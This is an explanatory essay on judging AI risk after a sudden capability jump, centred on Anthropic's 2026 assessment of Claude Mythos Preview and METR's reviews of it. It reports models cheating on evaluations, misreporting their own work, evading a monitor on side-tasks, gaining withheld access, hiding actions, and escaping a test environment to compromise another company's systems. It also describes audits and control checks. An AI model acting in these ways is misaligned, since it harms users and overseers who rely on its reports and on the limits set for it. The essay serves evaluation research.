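# Expert judgment after a sudden jump in AI capability

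## What is an AI capability jump, and how does it undo a threat assessment?

An AI capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is well above what the earlier trend predicted. For some skills, that trend is fairly precise. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the length of software engineering tasks AI systems could finish 80% of the time doubled roughly every seven months over six years. Task length is measured by the time a human professional would need. On that trend, a model that appears seven months after its predecessor should manage tasks about twice as long. If it manages tasks eight times as long, it has made 21 months of expected progress in seven.

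It takes statistical work to determine whether a single result of that kind marks a lasting change. Companies and governments usually have to decide sooner whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections, using tests and estimates made when models were weaker. Evaluators faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

### Who assesses frontier models, and when

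Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and their developers do most of the assessing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It reports that most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. Assessors focus on a few severe harms, chiefly help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The assessment then has to establish whether a new model has any of these capabilities.

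Quick automated checks begin during training. The cheapest full assessment takes days and compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. A jump rules out this comparison at once, because no older model is similar enough for its safety verdict to apply to the new one. If the new model is clearly stronger, evaluators test whether it can do something that experts believe holds attackers back, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic and most expensive method is to act out large parts of an attack, with and without the model. Depending on the results, the developer may release the model, add safeguards, restrict access to essential staff, tighten security for the rest of training, or stop.

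Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models complete unaided was doubling every few months. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses this finding. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were also reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. A US order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing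 Framework* reports that the administration has declined to produce key documents about the resulting framework, so outsiders cannot easily check what it requires. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, write tests and guidelines, and some review developers' safety arguments.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has released model A and is about to release model B. Its security team worries about a small extortion gang that can run ready-made hacking tools but cannot find new flaws in software. The gang wants to shut down a regional water utility. To get in, it needs an unknown flaw in the utility's remote-access software, which an AI model might find.

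This description is a threat model, which sets out who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help or act. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat models from an actor, a method of harm and a target. CSIS compares the things an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. The attacker already has some, such as money, access or expertise, and the important question is which of the missing ones the model supplies.

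A threat assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe the harms in a threat model are, given a particular model and its safeguards. The team puts the chance that model A can supply the missing skill at 2%, and rates a shutdown with A's help as severe but very unlikely. The team bases the 2% estimate on a rule-out test. When a model fails such a test, evaluators treat the failure as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This test has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string. The team sets the passing score at 24 because a trained junior security worker solves about that many. Model A solves 6.

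A baseline is the earlier model, trend or assessment against which evaluators judge a new model. When model B arrives, A and its assessment become the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the verdict. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' frameworks for comparing new models with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, even if the total increase in danger is large.

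A baseline can also distort the estimate through anchoring, which happens when a starting value influences a later estimate even though it is no longer informative. A reviewer has anchored if they learn that B solves 39 of the 40 challenges and raise the old estimate from 2% to 4% mainly because 2% was the number on the form. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a calibrated evaluator gives 50 claims an 80% probability, about 40 turn out to be true. The reviewer may have a good record of calibration, but a record earned on models like A is weak evidence of calibration on a model like B.

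B's score of 39 brings the test close to saturation, where models score so high that the test no longer separates them or sets an upper bound on what they might do. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation formally by two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically alike, and they are near the highest score observed. Their index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. They compute the error with the square root of the number of questions, in place of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. If the best model solves 39 of the 40 challenges and the fifth-best solves 37, R is about 0.41 and S about 0.84, which counts as high on a scale from 0 to 1. They found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. Older tests were more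 saturated, and keeping the questions private made little difference.

The index can also be high when the best models cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it is a much smaller problem for safety than clustering at a high score. If every model solves 5 of a test's 40 challenges, the results can't be used to rank the models, but they may still help rule out a dangerous capability.

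### The usual safety argument

Developers have largely relied on the argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument. For model A, the argument is as follows.

1. To shut down the utility, the gang must find a new flaw in the remote-access software. (The harm requires task X.)
2. The 40 challenges are a good stand-in for finding such flaws. (Test T stands in for X.)
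3. Model A, with good prompts and proper tools, scores far below the bar. (The model fails T.)
4. Therefore A adds little to the risk.

The version in *Safety Cases* (2024) adds premises, including that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse it.

Each premise can fail without any jump. Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle in the first premise, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers could combine two models that would each fail alone. The second premise infers from test results that a model lacks a capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to that step because the tests measure only behaviour on specific tasks. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does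 badly.

The third premise depends on how hard the evaluators try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. For misuse by people, though, they accept a weaker standard, under which evaluators need only get as much out of the model as an attacker could. This standard is demanding but may be achievable when the attacker is a small gang, and is much harder to meet when the attacker is a state.

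Model B solves 39 challenges, so the third premise is false for B and the conclusion loses its support. The gang may still be unable to shut down the utility, because planted weaknesses may be easier to find than flaws in real software, and the gang still has to move through the network and reach the pumps. CSIS describes a real example of this kind of gap in biology. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. A trial of that size could have missed a real effect, and the models are now old, but the result shows that success on a written task may not carry over to the whole task.

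In this invented example, the team thinks before any testing that there is a 30% chance that a new model can find flaws of the dangerous kind. In A's generation, models with that skill fail the test 5% of the time and models without it fail 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's failure lowers the estimate to about 2%. By B's generation, general coding ability has risen so much that models without the dangerous skill pass 90% of the time, against 95% for models that have it. B's pass therefore moves the estimate only from 30% to 31%, and nothing supports using the old 2% for B. If B's jump extends to neighbouring skills, the team has reason to start above 30%.

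Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Three kinds of damage

The mildest damage is an outdated estimate. Suppose B had solved 15 challenges. The threat model would still hold, B would be below the bar, and the test could still tell stronger models from weaker ones, but the 2% estimate would have been made for a different model. Rerunning the same assessment with current tools and prompts would fix this. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time anyway, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

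Once a model scores 39 out of 40, the test no longer measures anything useful. The team needs harder material, such as real software with flaws that the testers know and have kept secret, or a simulation of the whole attack. Both take time to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines a stopgap, studying how models solve the easy problems. The researchers tried to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder problems, using only correct solutions to problems that the best earlier models had already mastered. The best method, in which a language model compares solutions in pairs, had about a fifth of the prediction error of saturated scores alone. When the researchers applied the approach to earlier periods, however, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering.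 The stopgap is therefore least reliable when a jump comes from a new kind of model, which is when a team would most want it.

Third, the threat model may omit a route to harm that has become feasible. The team assumed that the gang needs an unknown flaw. But B can work around the clock at little cost, so the gang could have it check several hundred of the utility's small contractors for one badly protected account. No gang would have paid people to do that. The 40 challenges don't test for this route, and even a model that failed all of them might make it feasible, so the assessment can be wrong even when the test appears sound.

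More testing of the same kind will not fix the omission. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), automated testing searches a stated threat model efficiently but never finds harms that the threat model leaves out. The paper recommends bringing in evaluators who work in different settings from the developers, and automating only after they have expanded the list of threats. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can list novel attacks in advance. They ask developers to monitor use after release, to have a procedure for revising the safety argument, and to be able to take the model offline quickly. They also concede that harm may occur before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

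Their own template, which covers people who use AI to attack, shows how such gaps arise. In 2024 they described threats from AI systems acting on their own as speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A threat model that lists only human attackers does not cover that event.

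One jump can damage an assessment in all three ways. There is a good case for reviewing the threat model first, even though rerunning the old tests is the easiest repair and therefore tempting. A team that starts with harder tests may build them for a route that attackers no longer need.

### Why researchers disagree about how predictable jumps are

Evaluators could make these repairs in advance if they could predict jumps. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. The first edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes that some definitions require a capability to appear suddenly, while others require only that it appear as models are scaled up, without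 anyone having designed it in.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to jump, and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may be artefacts of scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show a sudden jump where a test with partial credit shows gradual improvement. This is a fair point about tests, but it is less reassuring about harm, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. If the success rate for each step rises to 95%, the whole attack succeeds about 60% of the time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes research on this effect, in which smooth progress in component skills produces an abrupt rise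 in the combined skill.

On that account, evaluators could forecast the jump by tracking the components. They would need to know which components matter, and how to find them for a given capability is still an open research question. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, arguing that the warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous capability or after it, and that a breakthrough in method could produce both at once. For the water utility, even the optimistic view helps only with routes the team has already thought of, and nobody was tracking how well models check contractors' accounts.

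## How did evaluators judge Claude Mythos Preview in 2026?

Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, in a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The *System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best, and reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work, but it still needed to know how dangerous the model was because its own staff had been using early versions since February 24.

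Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, although the model had saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests. The conclusion therefore relied on performance trends, which Anthropic calls noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable.

Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in a way that allowed for such evidence. Under older versions, staff had to decide whether each model needed a given level of protection, so they judged each test by whether it could rule a dangerous capability in or out. The new version keeps capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. This suits evaluators now that few tests can rule anything out, but an overall judgment is harder for outsiders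 to check than a score against a threshold.

### The tests that had already stopped working

One threshold concerns automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

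Anthropic's rule-out tests here were a set of research tasks. A model that could not do a day's or a week's worth of well-defined research was unlikely to transform a laboratory. Anthropic set the thresholds at levels it considers equal to a certain number of hours of human work.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 190× (427× with experimental tools) | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
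| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (share of hard tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that have one. Anthropic writes that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that the model falls short of the threshold. The model also cheated on two tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests, so staff checked the best scores by hand.

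Opus 4.6 had already passed several of the same levels, so this suite had lost most of its value one model generation before Mythos Preview. Harder replacements were scarce. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks it tracks are below Mythos Preview's level.

Anthropic had better tests for cybersecurity. It ran 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic then gave more weight to tests on real software. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, so the test could still distinguish the two. Another test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic reran the test without them to see whether the model could exploit others. Across both runs, Mythos Preview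 could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

Outside testers tried the model on simulated networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that no frontier model had finished before and that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, the setting closest to the invented water utility. Anthropic treats this failure as a sign that the improvement was limited. But the model's performance was still rising when it reached the cap on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it process more might get further. A real network might also have active defenders, which the simulations lacked.

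### Expert ratings on biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview met this threshold and applied strong safeguards regardless. The upper threshold covers helping expert-backed teams produce weapons that could be far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet it.

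More than a dozen specialists rated how much the model would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. If a third of them had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the upper threshold. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The experts found the model good at drawing together published research but poor at telling workable ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

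This is better evidence than a general impression, because the raters used a fixed scale and Anthropic stated what result would have worried it. But one expert warned that the model may seem most helpful where the user knows least, partly because people miss errors outside their own field. In a trial on writing a laboratory protocol for a known virus, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Participants in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, though they had an extra day. The groups had only about ten people each, so differences of one or two errors are hard to interpret.

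The threshold's wording could also be read in more than one way. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview, like many other models, already gives "significant help" to dangerous teams, because it makes them more productive in general. The company rejected that reading because it was unrelated to the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the policy. Its interpretation is defensible, but the people who interpreted the criterion already knew the model's results. A criterion fixed beforehand would have protected them better from interpreting it to fit those results.

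### What staff thought of the model

The evidence on automated research came mostly from inside Anthropic, which surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents said it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and verify its own work.

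One positive answer among 18 supports very few conclusions. Even if the 18 were a random sample of research staff, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff holding that view would run from almost zero to about 27%. The share of people who hold an opinion is also different from the probability that the opinion is right. If the one dissenter had worked with the model more closely than the other 17, that person's answer might deserve the most attention.

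Anthropic did not discuss the answers with respondents this time. It suspects that doing so would have reduced the number of positive answers, as happened with the previous model. Those conversations might have cleared up misunderstandings, but they could also have pushed people towards the answer the company expected, especially if interviewers questioned only the alarming replies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, particularly senior ones. The officer relied mainly on conversations with employees and on watching research work, rather than on the survey. The company calls this an informed judgment whose basis is "inherently difficult to make legible" to others, because the model does so well on any task precise enough to serve as a test.

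Anthropic published three examples of Claude Mythos Preview's failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing, and kept finding errors after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how a piece of software worked before the user asked it to run the simple test that settled the question. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments on a finished optimisation, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

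These examples show why a research manager would hesitate to hand over a project, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Staff picked them, with Claude's help, from internal complaints, and Anthropic offers no comparable sample of mistakes by junior researchers. A model with these faults could still speed up research a great deal if people caught the errors with little effort. Anthropic thought this unlikely because a narrow skill powerful enough to double the pace of progress would, in its view, be obvious to staff.

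An outside test suggested a larger change than the failures do. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the four. They also said that the problem was unusually easy to automate because results were quick to check, and that the model drew overconfident conclusions from too little testing.

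### METR's objections to an earlier survey

Anthropic had used a staff survey before, in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR published a critical review of the report's section on automated research. The review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions and details of follow-up with participants among the non-public material METR received.

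METR also criticized the wider argument for ignoring the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. This objection is more serious than the one about sample size, because even an accurate survey of whether a model can replace a researcher could fail to show that the model is helping researchers work much faster.

Yet METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but information from after the model's release persuaded it. This information included METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

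Those objections concerned Opus 4.6, and METR published them after the Mythos Preview card, so Anthropic could not have drawn on the published review in April. The later survey still shares at least one of the faults, because it had only 18 respondents. The kind of evidence that supported the February conclusion despite the objections was also less available for Mythos Preview. Evaluators can learn something from the absence of reports that a widely used model has automated a field, but they learn less from that absence when only selected partners can use the model.

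### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic also had to explain why its models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. If AI had caused that acceleration, the feedback loop might already have begun. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it had not, and called them independent.

The most direct evidence came from interviews. The people behind the advances that Anthropic could identify said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic admits that this is the point it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are research-sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. The interviewees know how the work was done, but they may underrate small contributions from a tool they use all day, and they have a natural interest in seeing the ideas as their own.

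Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development, because it did not yet exist. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that earlier AI models played no part. If they had caused the acceleration, the company would have had more reason for alarm, because its stronger new model would presumably add to it. The argument does show that evaluators could not use the index to settle what Mythos Preview would do next.

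The third reason was based on technical staff's estimates of how much more productive the model made them than working with no AI. The geometric mean was about 4×. Anthropic argued that this would raise the overall pace of progress by less than 2×, because research also needs computing power to try out ideas at scale. It estimated that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

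The reasoning can be written as a simple model, P = uᵉ, where P is the pace of progress, u is the productivity gain and e is the elasticity. If doubling the pace takes a gain of about 40×, then 40ᵉ = 2 and e is about 0.19. A gain of 4× then multiplies the pace by only about 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain would double it. The conclusion depends heavily on the elasticity, for which the card gives no figure.

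The 4× is also self-reported, and nobody has a good way to check it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that an earlier METR study found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. Many developers declined to join a new experiment with later tools because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers believe this biases their estimate of the speedup downwards. They also could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. The tools had improved greatly by 2026, so the old slowdown does not refute the 4×. It does show that the effect on experienced people needs to be measured, which has become harder as the tools have spread.

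Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Following up the claims was a sensible check on early excitement about a new model but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it covered only positive claims. No one searched for contributions that staff had overlooked, and many modest contributions could together speed up a laboratory.

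Apart from the point about timing, the reasons depend largely on what Anthropic's staff believed about their own work. If staff misjudge how much AI helps them, the interviews, productivity estimates and reviews of early claims could all be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic's stated confidence reflected some of this risk. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

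### The 24-hour review

In February, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its staff's agentic tools for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so with any model. Until then, staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Agentic tools let a model act on code and computers by itself, so a badly behaved model could have damaged Anthropic's own systems, and training had shown that Mythos Preview would be very capable.

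A team from alignment (the study of whether models behave as their developers intend), interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. An automated auditor probed the model's behaviour on a larger scale than usual, and a second version suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test. Other checks looked for deliberate underperformance, skill at evading safeguards, and reasoning the model could do without writing it down. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and reviewed the model's conduct in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

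The model refused the thefts even under pressure. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the block. But the checks also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes misrepresented its own work, for instance by reporting steps it had not carried out.

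The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. The model published internal technical material against a user's wishes. When asked to stop one evaluation, it took down similar evaluations belonging to other users. In several cases it gained access that staff had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim of its own. The company admits it did not know the level of risk when it deployed the early versions internally. It has seen no incidents as severe from the final model.

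In a later retrospective, Anthropic identified several causes for the miss. The automated auditor struggles to simulate the very long working sessions in which the trouble arose. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts. Restricting the model to a small group during the review kept everyone else safe, but it meant the model encountered fewer kinds of situations. The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. The company also wished it had rehearsed the checks on an even earlier version, to fix technical problems beforehand.

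Rarity alone would have made the attempts at concealment hard to detect. Anthropic found them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. At a rate of one in 100,000, 10,000 independent samples would have about a 10% chance of including a case, and a team would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. More hours would have helped only if the additional samples came from long sessions resembling real work.

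A clean result from the review was therefore good evidence against common or obvious misbehaviour, but weak evidence about rare misbehaviour in long sessions. Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks. The go-ahead was reasonable for that purpose, and the monitoring that continued afterwards caught the remaining problems. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

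Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test of its inclinations, and Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model the company had released. Yet Anthropic thinks it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people gave it harder work and more freedom, and its failures could do more damage. If serious misbehaviour becomes half as frequent but ten times as harmful, expected harm rises fivefold, so an evaluator who looks only at the rate will wrongly conclude that the risk has fallen.

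Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, explicitly adjusts one argument for the size of the jump. Earlier models had shown no signs of coherent harmful goals over long periods of use, which gave Anthropic some reason to expect the same of Mythos Preview. The company gave this argument less weight than before because the capability gap was larger than between previous releases. It rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable at this level of capability but unacceptable for much stronger models.

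### How the judgments held up

The margins narrowed quickly. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic called its decision on biological weapons a "much less clear judgment". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low and updated the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can correct bad wording, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a verdict changed because of the model or because of the threshold.

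In October, METR published a review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

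As in May, METR accepted a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. This time its agreement would stay valid for less time, because it relied on an inability argument. Such an argument no longer holds after the next large improvement in capability, and Anthropic's models were improving fast.

METR's next study measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Their main estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times,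 and other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the main estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The study lends some support to what Anthropic's researchers said in the April interviews. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic's productivity calculation looks less secure. With the elasticity of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's April figures, AI could account for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration only if it made staff roughly 15 to 18 times as productive. Either the productivity gain had risen about fourfold since April,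 or progress responds more strongly to productivity than Anthropic assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. Newer models make some increase in the productivity gain likely, but the published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the study, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. July 15 was 14 weeks after the April card.

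Anthropic's own view was closer to METR's than its public statement suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the threshold was exactly two and the uncertainty was wide, the two wordings imply different verdicts even though they describe almost the same belief.

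Anthropic had also changed how its policy treats uncertainty about the cause of faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July: a model crosses the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Uncertainty about the cause therefore counts towards crossing, whereas in April Anthropic had argued that it could confidently credit human researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

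Outsiders have limited ways to decide who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR on the evidence that influenced it most. Even those with access had to use judgment. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers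 and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about it.

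## How can one tell a break in the trend from a single surprising result?

A trend break is a lasting change in the process that produces the observations, and no single result can show that a change will last. METR had a year of models to look back on when it concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, while Anthropic had only one model in April. A single result can still make a break more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the increase.

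### Weighing one result

The rule multiplies the odds that a team gave beforehand by a likelihood ratio:

odds of a break after the result = odds before × (probability of the result with a break ÷ probability of the result without one)

Suppose a team gives a 5% chance that the next model will follow a new trend. The model turns out to be 7 months ahead, matching what the old trend predicted for a model released 7 months later. Earlier models scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. The team would know much less about what to expect after a break, so for that case it assumes a standard deviation of 6 months, still centred on the old trend because a break can also be a slowdown. With normal distributions, the probability density at 7 months is 0.034 with a break and 0.0032 without one. The likelihood ratio is about 10.6, which raises the probability of a break from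 5% to 36%.

| Lead over the trend | Likelihood ratio | From a 5% prior | From a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.76 | 4% | 16% |
| 5 months | 2.2 | 10% | 35% |
| 7 months | 10.6 | 36% | 73% |
| 10 months | 310 | 94% | 99% |

A lead of less than about 3.6 months counts slightly against a break, because ordinary scatter explains it better. For longer leads the ratio rises very steeply, mainly because large chance deviations are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Real scatter often has fatter tails, so the 310 in the last row is not very reliable.

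The probability of a break before the result is known matters as much as the result itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds one break in about four years of its index of frontier models, in April 2024, when the best score began to rise 90% faster. If a model that advances the frontier appears every two or three months, there would be 16 to 24 such models in four years, so one break implies a probability of 4% to 6% per model. One event is weak evidence for any rate, though. A team that knew the developer had trained a much larger model, or had changed its training method, would have good reason to start with a probability nearer 20%.

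The calculation also assumes that the team knows the lead exactly. If measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 months is added to the scatter in both cases, the likelihood ratio for a 7-month lead drops from 10.6 to 1.7. A starting probability of a break of 5% then rises only to 8%, and one of 20% rises only to 30%.

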